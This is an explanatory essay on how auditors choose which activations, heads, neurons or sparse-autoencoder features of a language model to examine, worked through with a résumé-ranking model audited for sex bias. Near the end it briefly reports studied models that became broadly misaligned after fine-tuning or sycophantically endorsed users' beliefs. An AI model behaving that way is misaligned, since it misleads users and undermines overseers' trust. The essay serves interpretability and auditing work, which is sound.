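# Choosing audit targets in neural networks by tracing information flow from inputs to outputs

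## What an auditor examines inside a network, and why targets must be chosen

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long sequence of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Developers design a training process that sets the network's parameters, the numbers it multiplies by, instead of writing its rules themselves. They almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. Auditors use its methods for the narrower job of checking whether a particular network reaches its outputs in an acceptable way.

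An auditor who holds the parameters can record every number that the network computes on a given input. But a large language model computes billions of numbers for a couple of pages of text, and the auditor has time to study very few of them. She therefore has to choose audit targets, which are the activations, components, features or pathways she will examine. Many methods choose targets by information flow, looking for the parts of the network through which information about some variable passes on its way from input to output. Finding such a part does not establish that the network uses it to produce its output, which is harder to determine.

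### A model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company gives a language model a job description and a résumé and asks it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the applicant should be interviewed. The company then ranks all the applicants by the probability the model assigns to "Yes". An auditor has to find out whether the model uses the applicant's sex.

The case is realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) study language models in this same screening role, using names and pronouns to signal sex. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

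An auditor can test a hiring model from outside by submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores. This shows whether the name matters on the résumés she tried. But a résumé can also reveal the applicant's sex through other cues, such as a women's hockey team or a turn of phrase, and swapping or deleting the name leaves those in place. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work on hiring tools in which unequal outcomes could arise even though the developers had left protected attributes out of the inputs. The auditor therefore has a reason to look inside the model, to see whether it infers the applicant's sex and how it uses that information.

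### One forward pass

The ranking model is a transformer, the architecture behind current large language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. One run of the model, from text to prediction, is called a forward pass. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position.

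*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, while the stream itself does no processing.

A layer does this twice. First comes the attention block, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, multiplies the vectors it finds there by a learned matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. Heads thus move information from one token to another. Then comes the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which treats each position separately: one matrix turns the stream into a long list of numbers, a non-linear function changes each of them,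 and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the stream's width. Each number after the non-linear function is a neuron. In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\left(X_{\leq i}^{l-1}\right), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

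where $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $X_{\leq i}$ stands for the streams at all positions up to $i$, and $h$ runs over the heads. (A rescaling step before each block is left out here.)

After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, and the company reads off the probability of "Yes".

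Two facts about this design make tracing possible. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that the prediction comes from the stream at the last position, the only position with access to the whole input. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components can pass information between layers and positions only through the residual stream. So if the applicant's first name near the top of the résumé affects the answer, attention heads must have carried something about it to the last position, in one or more hops.

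### What the auditor can look at, and what she can change

An activation is the set of numbers that part of the network produces while processing one input, such as the residual stream at the applicant's first name after layer 20 on one résumé. A different résumé produces a different activation, but the parameters stay the same. A component is a part of the network that computes something: an attention head (for example, the ninth head of layer 31), an MLP block or a single neuron. Usage varies a little, and in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) apply the word mainly to neurons and heads, which they acknowledge is imprecise.

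Network components such as neurons and attention heads do not correspond well to individual concepts. One neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, to use an illustration from Mueller and colleagues. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so must store them as overlapping directions.

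Researchers are therefore interested in features, which are directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept each. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a total that shows how strongly the concept is present. A feature for sex in the ranking model would give high totals on women's résumés and low totals on men's. Karvonen and Marks obtain a gender direction by averaging the activations on inputs from each group and subtracting one average from the other, with some rescaling. The term "feature" is less precise than this suggests, and Ferrando and colleagues say the field has no agreed definition of it.

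Subtracting averages works only for a concept that the auditor can name in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without the name. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation $z$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert z - \text{SAE}(z)\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z)\rVert_1$$

where $h(z)$ holds the strength of each feature on the list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature strength and so pushes most features to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The SAE in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) expands 4,096 numbers into a list of 65,536 features, of which about 91 are active on an average input. At the name "Maria", an SAE might return one feature that a person would label "female given name" and another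 for Spanish-speaking countries. The labels are somebody's later interpretation, and the sum reproduces the activation only approximately.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The auditor could take the layer-20 activations from a few thousand résumés, label each with the applicant's sex, and fit a probe to tell the two groups apart.

Besides observing a run, the auditor can intervene in it and see how the answer changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average or another fixed value. For example, she might replace the output of the ninth head of layer 31 with its average over 500 résumés. The choice of value matters because a zero can put the network into a state that no real input produces. Activation patching inserts an activation that the network produced on a different input. She might record the layer-20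 activation for a résumé headed "Adam", insert it when she runs the same résumé headed "Anna", and watch the probability of "Yes". Steering adds a direction to the activations during a run to change the output, for example a multiple of the gender direction at every position of the résumé.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that is claimed to carry out a task. In the ranking model, it might consist of a head that copies information from the name to the last position, an MLP block that combines that information with the job title, and the connections linking them to the output.

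### The scale of the choice

Llama 3 70B, for example, is a language model from Meta whose parameters are public. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and each layer has 64 attention heads and 28,672 neurons. If the job description and the résumé total 1,000 tokens, there are 80,000 residual-stream vectors (80 layers times 1,000 tokens), each of them a possible target. The attention heads, neurons and SAE features are further possible targets.

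| Unit | In the network | On one input of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream vectors | 80 per token | 80,000 |
| Attention heads | 5,120 | 5,120,000 outputs |
| MLP neurons | 2,293,760 | 2,293,760,000 values |
| Active SAE features, layer 50 only | about 121 per token | about 121,000 |

The figure for SAE features comes from an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, published for a later Llama model of the same size. The figure looks small only because that SAE covers one of the model's 80 layers.

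Testing candidates by ablation or patching takes one forward pass each, as Mueller and colleagues note. At an illustrative one second per pass, testing the 80,000 vectors would take 22 hours for one résumé, and testing the 2.3 billion neuron values would take about 73 years. More hardware shortens this, and approximations that score all the candidates in a few passes shorten it much further, though their scores are estimates. The auditor's own time is harder to increase, and spending ten minutes on each of the 80,000 vectors would take more than six years of forty-hour weeks.

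These are all single candidates, but two heads may do together what neither does alone. The 5,120 heads make about 13 million pairs and $2^{5120}$ possible sets. The network has 160 blocks, an attention block and an MLP block in each layer, and a pathway from the first layer to the output can pass through any block or skip it by staying in the residual stream. This allows $2^{160}$ pathways, or about $10^{48}$, even at a single token position. Any activation space also contains infinitely many directions. A probe or an SAE narrows these to one direction or a finite list, so whoever trained it has already made part of the auditor's choice.

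### Three questions about one target

Suppose the auditor has chosen the layer-20 activation at the applicant's first name. The auditor can ask whether the activation contains information about the applicant's sex, whether the model's answer on this résumé depends on it, and by which route its effect reaches the answer. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

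An activation contains information about sex if someone who saw only the activation could guess the applicant's sex better than without it. This definition does not depend on the model's output. The activation at the name token almost certainly contains this information, because the name itself reveals the applicant's sex. A probe that accurately predicts sex from an activation therefore shows that the two are correlated, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is no evidence that the model uses the information.

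Dependence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise: had the activation been different, the answer would have been different too. Mueller and colleagues write the size of the effect as

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the résumé, $z$ is the chosen activation, $z_1$ is its natural value, and $z_2$ is the value the auditor substitutes. The "do" marks that she sets the value by hand. The metric $m$ summarises the output, for instance as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If the substitution lowers that difference from 1.4 to 0.5, the effect is 0.9 for this résumé, substitute and metric.

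Even if the answer to both questions is yes, this doesn't show that the model uses the applicant's sex. The activation at "Maria" also contains information about nationality, age and perhaps religion, and the model's answer may depend on those instead. To attribute the effect to sex, the auditor needs a substitute that differs in sex and as little else as possible, which is hard to find with names.

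The route matters because a component can affect the output in two ways. Its contribution can stay in the residual stream until the unembedding turns it into logits, which is a direct effect, or a later component can use it to compute something new, which is an indirect effect. (In IE, "indirect" instead refers to the input's effect through $z$.) Ordinary activation patching recomputes everything downstream, so it measures both effects together. Path patching, a refinement described by Ferrando and colleagues, can separate them by changing the value only along chosen connections. In the ranking model, information about sex might raise or lower "Yes" directly, or it might change how a later MLP block processes a two-year gap in employment. The total effect could be the same in both cases, but an auditor would have to explain or repair the ranking differently.

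### Four ways of choosing

The auditor of the ranking model starts from a concept and looks for the parts of the network that correspond to it. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with starting from the parts and working out what each one does. An auditor who does not yet know what to suspect starts from the parts.

Auditors choose their targets in four broad ways. The first is to measure where information about a variable is present, typically with probes at many layers and positions, and examine the places where it shows up most clearly. The second is to trace back from the output towards the input, following the parts with the highest attribution, a score that estimates how much a part contributed to that output. The third, which is stricter, is to accept a target only if replacing its activation with one from another input changes the output as the auditor's hypothesis predicts. The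 fourth is to choose without tracing, by a rule set beforehand. For example, a tool from *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, returns SAE features from layer 50 on 50 fixed prompts.

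## Choosing targets by measuring where information is present

An auditor who works by observation records a network's activations on many inputs and tests which activations predict a variable, such as the applicant's sex. Because she doesn't change the network, her results describe its normal operation, whereas an ablation or a patch could push it into an unrealistic state. She can also reuse the recordings for other variables. For the ranking model, she can record activations on 4,000 résumés once and use them to trace sex, age and years of experience, while patching would need a new substitute and new runs for each variable.

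Neuroscientists have even stronger reasons to prefer observation. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) developed a theory of information flow for experiments in which a researcher shows a subject a stimulus and records the brain's response. They deliberately left out measures that require manipulating the system. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) points out that a brain has many possible intervention sites and that an intervention may be irreversible, so researchers want to narrow down the sites beforehand. An auditor can undo her interventions, but she also has more candidate sites than she can test.

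A researcher can track several variables at once only if they are independent in the sample. The 2020 paper gives the example of stimuli with two shapes and two colours. The researcher can track shape and colour separately if she shows all four combinations equally often, but if the frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, shape also gives information about colour. Likewise, if most of the nurses among the 4,000 applicants are women, an activation that contains the applicant's occupation also contains information about sex. The auditor can prevent this by including equal numbers of men and women from each occupation.

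### Two edges that carry nothing separately

Venkatesh and colleagues model a system as a graph of nodes that send each other transmissions in discrete time steps. Each node computes its outgoing transmissions from its incoming ones and possibly its own random noise. The message $M$, the variable the researcher wants to follow, enters at step zero. In a trained neural network, the steps are layers and the nodes add no noise, but the transmissions still vary because the inputs do.

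The theory measures information as mutual information, $I(M;X)$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about $M$ from learning $X$. If $M$ is a balanced binary variable, such as sex in a sample of half men and half women, it has one bit of uncertainty, so $I(M;X)$ lies between 0 and 1 bit.

Any acceptable definition of flow must satisfy what the paper calls the Broken Telephone property: if no edge carries information about $M$ at some step, no edge may carry any at a later step. (A node's memory counts as an edge to itself.) The obvious definition, that an edge carries information about $M$ whenever $I(M;X) > 0$ for its transmission $X$, violates this property.

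To see why, let $M$ be a fair coin flip known to node A, and let $Z$ be a second fair coin flip, made by node C. Node A sends node B the exclusive-or $M \oplus Z$, which is 1 if the two flips differ and 0 if they match. Node C sends $Z$ to B.

| $M$ | $Z$ (second edge) | $M \oplus Z$ (first edge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the first edge carries a 1, the second or third row applies. These rows are equally likely, and $M$ is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the 1 reveals nothing about $M$. A 0 reveals nothing either. The second edge carries $Z$, an independent coin flip. Each edge alone therefore carries zero bits about $M$, but the pair carries the full bit, because node B can combine them to get $(M \oplus Z) \oplus Z = M$. By the obvious definition, the information vanishes at this step and reappears at the next.

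The repair is to measure what an edge adds for someone who already knows other edges. Given $Z$, the first edge reveals $M$ completely, so $I(M; M \oplus Z \mid Z) = 1$ bit. Conditioning on a single other edge isn't enough in general, because A could mix in two coins from two different nodes, and B would then need all three edges. Conditioning on all the other edges fails too. If a second copy of $M \oplus Z$ reaches B by another route, neither copy adds anything once the other is known. The final definition therefore allows any subset. An edge $E_t$ at step $t$ carries information flow about $M$ if

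$$\exists\, S \subseteq \mathcal{E}_t \setminus \{E_t\} \quad \text{such that} \quad I\left(M; X(E_t) \mid X(S)\right) > 0$$

where $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the set of all edges at that step. Venkatesh and colleagues call this M-information flow.

The edge from C counts as carrying information about $M$, although C received no information about $M$ when it computed $Z$. The paper's defence is that $Z$ and $M \oplus Z$ are statistically alike. Each is a fair coin flip, independent of $M$, and the two together reveal $M$. No measure based on observation alone can count one as carrying information about $M$ and not the other. The trace can therefore lead an auditor to a component that never received any information about the applicant's sex.

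### An unbroken path from input to output

The definition of M-information flow guarantees that if an output node's transmissions depend on $M$, at least one path from the nodes where $M$ entered to that output node carries M-information flow on every edge.

If no such path existed, the output node could not be reached from the input along flow-carrying edges. No edge from a reachable node to an unreachable one carries flow, or the second node would be reachable too. The earliest unreachable nodes therefore receive no information about $M$, even from all their incoming edges jointly, so what they send is independent of $M$. The same holds for later unreachable nodes, up to the output node, which contradicts the assumption that its transmissions depend on $M$.

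Once the auditor knows which edges carry flow, an ordinary graph search backwards from the output quickly finds all the paths. Which paths it finds depends on how the auditor defines $M$. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate this with the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that splits a signal into frequencies. When $M$ selects between the inputs [0, 0, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1, 0], only the part of the network that handles the even-numbered samples carries flow. A different pair of signals produces different paths through the same network. In the ranking model, information about sex could likewise take one path when it comes from a first name and another when it comes from a women's hockey team.

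The guarantee also requires the auditor to observe every edge. If a step contains information about $M$ that her recordings of the previous step lack, something she did not record must have carried it.

### From edges to neurons, and from accuracy to bits

For neural networks, Venkatesh and colleagues adapted the definition in 2021. A neuron sends the same activation along all its outgoing connections, scaled by a different weight each time, so all of them carry the same information. The flow therefore belongs to the neuron. To compare neurons the authors also needed an amount instead of a yes or no, and they took the largest value over all subsets $S$ of the same layer:

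$$\mathcal{F}_M(V) = \max_{S}\; I\left(M; X(V) \mid X(S)\right), \qquad \mathcal{F}_M(E) = |w(E)|\,\mathcal{F}_M(V)$$

Here $V$ is a neuron, $E$ is one of its outgoing edges, and $w(E)$ is that edge's weight. The paper describes the weighting as a heuristic based on the idea that, given the same activation, a larger weight has more influence on the next neuron.

Researchers measured the flow of information about two variables through small networks, some of which used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In those networks, the variables were the person's sex and true income class. A neuron with a high ratio of sex information to income information is a promising target for reducing bias with little loss of accuracy. A high flow alone does not prove that the output depends on the neuron. The researchers give counterexamples and test the link by pruning.

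Mutual information is hard to measure directly, so they estimated it from a classifier's accuracy. They trained a classifier to predict $M$ from the activations and measured its accuracy $a$ on examples it had not seen. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain $M$ can still be if somebody can guess it this well. For a balanced binary variable it gives

$$I(M;X) \geq 1 - H_b(1-a), \qquad H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

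At 90% accuracy, the remaining uncertainty is at most $H_b(0.1) = 0.47$ bits, so the activation contains at least 0.53 bits about $M$.

| Accuracy on unseen examples | Information, at least |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

Conditional mutual information is estimated by subtraction: $I(M;X_1 \mid X_2) = I(M;X_1,X_2) - I(M;X_2)$. If a classifier reaches 90% accuracy from two neurons together and 75% from the second alone, the estimate for the first given the second is 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34 bits. This estimate is no longer a lower bound, because the subtracted term may be too low. It can also be negative, in which case it is set to zero.

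How tight the bound is depends on the classifier. In the exclusive-or example, a linear classifier given both edges gets at most three of the four rows right. That 75% accuracy gives a lower bound of 0.19 bits, although the true value is one bit. Venkatesh and colleagues had this problem with their synthetic data, where a linear classifier did very poorly and they had to use a non-linear one.

### Why nobody can search all the subsets

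In a layer with three neurons, each neuron has four subsets of the other neurons to try, counting the empty one. The 2020 paper puts the practical limit for a fully connected graph at about five or six nodes, since $N$ nodes have $N^2$ edges and $2^{N^2}$ subsets of edges. In a single layer of Llama 3 70B at one token position, each of the 28,672 neurons has $2^{28{,}671}$ subsets of the other neurons, a number with more than 8,600 digits.

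The auditor could try small subsets first and stop early, as the paper suggests. But one layer's neurons make about 411 million pairs, and a search of pairs would miss a variable spread over three neurons, as in the example with two coins. Testing one neuron with each of its 28,671 possible partners at a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce about 1,400 false alarms if there were nothing to find, and a stricter threshold makes real flows harder to detect. Even for a network with five hidden layers of six neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits, Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the classifiers with a faster estimate based on correlations, which gives no bound.

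### A whole layer as a complete cross-section

The search is unnecessary if the auditor only wants to know whether a layer as a whole contains information about $M$. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that at least one edge at a given step carries M-information flow exactly when the transmissions at that step jointly depend on $M$. They also show that this joint information about $M$ never increases from one step to the next.

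In a transformer, the "whole layer" should be the residual stream after one layer at every token position. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes a forward pass as a grid, with token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, in which information moves only upwards and to the right. One full row of this grid is a complete cross-section. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the next-token probabilities are a deterministic function of any such row. The proof goes layer by layer, because every later attention block and MLP block takes its input from the row below it and otherwise uses only fixed parameters. The paper also tests this on six models with up to 4 billion parameters by patching residual streams between runs on different tasks, and finds no difference between the patched and original output distributions.

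With $X^l$ for the row after layer $l$, it follows that

$$I(M; \text{output}) \;\leq\; I(M; X^l) \;\leq\; I(M; \text{input})$$

This is the data processing inequality, which holds for any chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. Within one forward pass, any information the output contains about the applicant's sex must also be present in row 20.

Smaller slices have no such guarantee. The stream at the last position alone is incomplete, because attention heads in later layers can still copy information from other positions. The neurons of one MLP block are incomplete even when taken at all positions, because information can bypass them through the residual stream. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs a new forward pass for each token, so the row must also cover the text it has written.

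If the auditor could establish that row 20 contains no information about sex on her sample of résumés, the model's answers on those résumés would be statistically independent of sex, whatever the remaining 60 layers do. She would not need to examine any heads or neurons above that layer.

She can hardly ever establish it, though. A classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on information, and a proof of absence needs an upper one. If her probe stays at 50%, another probe might still succeed. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the information to be there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six language models turned up no two prompts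 with the same state. (The proof does not cover deliberate exceptions such as rounding the parameters to fewer digits.)

The last state therefore identifies the whole résumé. So does every row beneath it, because the last state is a function of each row. Every row then has exactly as much mutual information with the applicant's sex as the résumé does, so the auditor cannot use mutual information to choose between layer 20 and layer 60.

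A positive result is also inconclusive, because the model's answer may not depend on the information. Even if the answers contain information about sex, the model may not use sex. If the men in the sample have more experience, a model that uses only experience will produce answers from which someone could partly guess sex.

### Probing layer by layer

In practice, auditors measure how easily a simple classifier can read the variable, which is narrower than measuring mutual information. A variable can be hard to read from an activation even when the information is certainly there. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this distinction for whole prompts. The hidden states have only one correct decoding, but it is difficult to compute efficiently.

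*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the layer-by-layer version of this measurement. No layer adds information to what the previous one held, but later layers can rearrange that information until a linear classifier can separate the classes. Probe accuracy can therefore rise with depth even though mutual information cannot. The paper compares this to an image file, whose raw bytes contain more information than the image itself, although a person can tell whether there is a lion only from the image.

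Usable information turns this into a definition. It fixes a family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, for instance all linear ones, and measures how much the best member of the family improves its predictions when it sees the activation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to M) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(M) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(M \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any classifier in the family achieves. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) computes this quantity at each layer of a language model, on the grounds that mutual information does not capture what a given family of models can use in practice. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) prefers it to probe accuracy, which partly reflects how well the probe itself can fit the data, and restricts its probes to linear classifiers.

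To choose targets in the ranking model, the auditor picks a few positions with a fixed role, such as the last token of the applicant's name and the last token of the prompt. For each position, at each of the 80 layers, she trains a probe for sex on part of her 4,000 résumés and tests it on the rest. With two positions, this takes 160 probes but only one forward pass per résumé. She then examines the layers where accuracy rises steeply or peaks.

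The two positions should give different curves. Accuracy at the name token will be high from the earliest layers because the name itself reveals sex. The state there cannot reflect a hockey team mentioned later in the prompt, because each state depends only on the text up to its position. The last token is the same in every prompt, so its starting vector contains nothing about the applicant. Suppose a probe's accuracy there stays near 50% up to layer 25 and reaches 90% by layer 35. Attention heads must have moved information about sex to the last position, and it became easy to decode between those layers. The auditor can now examine ten layers instead of 80, and she has not had to change the network, but she does not yet know whether any later component uses the information.

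She should measure the probe's accuracy on résumés it was not trained on. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), a probing study of how reasoning develops inside language models, derives a limit on the training accuracy a probe could reach by memorising labels. The limit falls towards chance as the number of examples grows relative to the probe's capacity. A linear probe on Llama 3 70B has 8,192 weights, so even at one bit per weight it could memorise 4,000 labels, and high training accuracy would not show that the information is present in the model's activations.

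A score also needs something to compare it with. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a layer adds to a baseline $B$, by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the layer together:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to M \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(M \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(M \mid B, X)$$

Measured against a baseline of the word embeddings, deeper layers added more information about properties such as part of speech than separate probes had suggested. A separate probe's score falls when a layer discards the word's identity, even if the layer has added information from the context. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) pairs this kind of baseline, or floor, with a ceiling, the score that the full input supports. An auditor could use a classifier given only the first name as the floor and one given the whole résumé as the ceiling. If these score 88% and 97%, a probe that scores 90%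 at layer 35 has found little information beyond what the name provides.

This kind of comparison can also link two targets. *Message-Relevant Dimension Reduction of Neural Populations* (2024), a follow-up to the 2020 framework, proposes that one group of neurons forwards a message to another if the second contains nothing about the message that the first lacks, or $I(M; C_2 \mid C_1) = 0$. The auditor could take the name position at layer 20 as $C_1$ and the last position at layer 35 as $C_2$. If she can predict sex better from the last position than from the name position, some of the information came from elsewhere in the résumé, and she should probe the positions of other cues next. To detect lies, for example, some auditors train a probe at one layer chosen in advance instead of searching over layers.

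## Choosing targets by tracing back from the output

A probe may show that the last position contains information about the applicant's sex by layer 35, even though the model's answer does not depend on it. An auditor can avoid this problem by tracing back from the output. She picks an output that matters, such as a low score for a well-qualified applicant, estimates how much each part of the network contributed to it, and examines the parts with the largest estimated contributions. She doesn't have to choose a variable in advance, as she would with a probe, so the trace could lead her to a gap in employment, a postcode or something she had not thought of.

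The other argument for this approach is that it is faster. At one second per pass, patching every attention-head output of Llama 3 70B separately would take 59 days for one résumé, while gradients can estimate the effects of all these patches in about four seconds. The estimates can be inexact as long as they rank the parts that matter near the top, because the auditor can then actually patch the first few hundred and discard those that have no effect.

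### Gradient times change in activation

Let $m$ be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and let $a$ be one activation in the ranking model. With the prompt fixed, $m$ is a function of $a$, and its gradient $\nabla m(a)$ lists how fast $m$ changes as each number in $a$ increases. If the auditor replaces $a$ with $a'$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(a') - m(a) \;\approx\; \nabla m(a) \cdot (a' - a) = \sum_k \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}\,(a'_k - a_k)$$

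For example, suppose an activation made up of two numbers changes from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.5, 3.0), and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation is (0.4, −0.1). The estimated effect is 0.4 × (−0.5) + (−0.1) × 2.0 = −0.4, so the logit difference should fall by about 0.4.

This is fast because a single backward pass computes the gradients for all the candidates. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, producing the gradient for every activation along the way.

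The estimate is exact if $m$ changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$, but otherwise it can be badly wrong. For example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. If $x$ is 2 and we replace it with a baseline value of 0, the true change is $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 2 = 0, even though $x$ is responsible for the entire output. Taking the gradient at the baseline instead gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is twice the true change.

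Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to $x$:

$$\text{IG} = (x - x')\int_0^1 f'\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2, and 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the true change. In practice, the auditor averages over a limited number of points. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so ten points take about ten times as much compute as one.

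She can avoid some plateaus by using the logit difference as her metric, because it does not flatten out as the probability does. When the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.999, the gradient of that probability with respect to the "Yes" logit is only 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so nearly every part of the network gets a score close to zero.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the first-order estimate to approximate activation patching. The auditor needs two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the same résumé headed "Adam" and "Anna". She runs the model on both and records the activations, then runs a backward pass on the "Anna" prompt. The score of an activation is

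$$(a_{\text{Adam}} - a_{\text{Anna}}) \cdot \nabla m(a_{\text{Anna}})$$

which estimates how much $m$ would change if she inserted the "Adam" activation into the "Anna" run. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the whole procedure costs about four. GPT-2 XL, an older language model, has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Nanda therefore puts the speed-up at 30,000 times.

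Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and because the model rescales the stream before each block, what matters is the size of a change relative to the whole stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, while replacing the stream itself is a very large change. The auditor of the ranking model should therefore rely on these scores for heads but run real patches on residual-stream vectors, at least in the layers and positions she cares about.

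The scores of the heads in one layer sum to the score of their attention block, but scores can't be summed across layers this way because a later head's activation partly depends on an earlier head's. The method can also miss parts that matter only in combination. Suppose $m$ is the product of two activations that are both 0 for "Anna" and both 1 for "Adam". Changing both from 0 to 1 raises $m$ by 1, but the gradient of $m$ with respect to each is 0 at the "Anna" values. Actually patching one activation at a time would miss these parts too.

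In one case, the linear estimate may even be more useful than a real patch. Some heads in GPT-2 Small take over when another head stops working, so a real patch of that head can show little effect. The linear estimate doesn't track this compensation accurately and may still give the head a high score. Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and other methods for confirming them. When generating hypotheses, missing a component is worse than raising a false alarm, which a real patch can rule out.

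The same passes also yield scores for connections. Since the residual stream is a sum, the auditor can split the estimate into one term for each earlier component. For a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$,

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{Adam}} - u_{\text{Anna}}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\, m$$

where $u$ stands for that component's output. Researchers call this edge attribution patching. Once the gradients are available, each connection takes little more than one multiplication of vectors. The auditor can use the scores to see whether a head that reads the applicant's name affects the answer directly or through an MLP block ten layers later.

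### From paired completions to a list of features

A high-scoring head still leaves the auditor to find out what the head does. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, score SAE features instead, which are often easier to interpret. Earlier work at the company had compared a model before and after fine-tuning and selected the features whose activations had changed most. That approach needs two closely related models, and a feature can change a great deal without causing the behaviour. The newer procedure needs only one model:

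1. Collect prompts on which the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes doesn't. From each prompt, sample one completion with the behaviour and one without it.
2. Record the activation $a_t$ at a middle layer for every token $t$ of the prompt. For each completion, compute the gradient $g_t$ of the loss $L$, the negative log-probability that the model gives to that completion.
3. Score every SAE feature at every token of the prompt.
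4. Average each feature's scores over the tokens, subtract its average for the completion without the behaviour from its average for the one with it, and average the differences over all the pairs.
5. Keep the 100 features with the largest differences.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs to run this on a model that had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They used 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Their SAEs typically have two million features, so the list keeps one in 20,000.

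The score in step 3 estimates how much less likely the completion would be without the feature. Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, so that $a_t \cdot d_i$ is its strength at token $t$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the average activation over a large and varied set of prompts. If the auditor replaces the feature's strength with its average, the loss changes by approximately

$$\delta_{i,t} = (g_t \cdot d_i)\,(\bar{a} \cdot d_i - a_t \cdot d_i) = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

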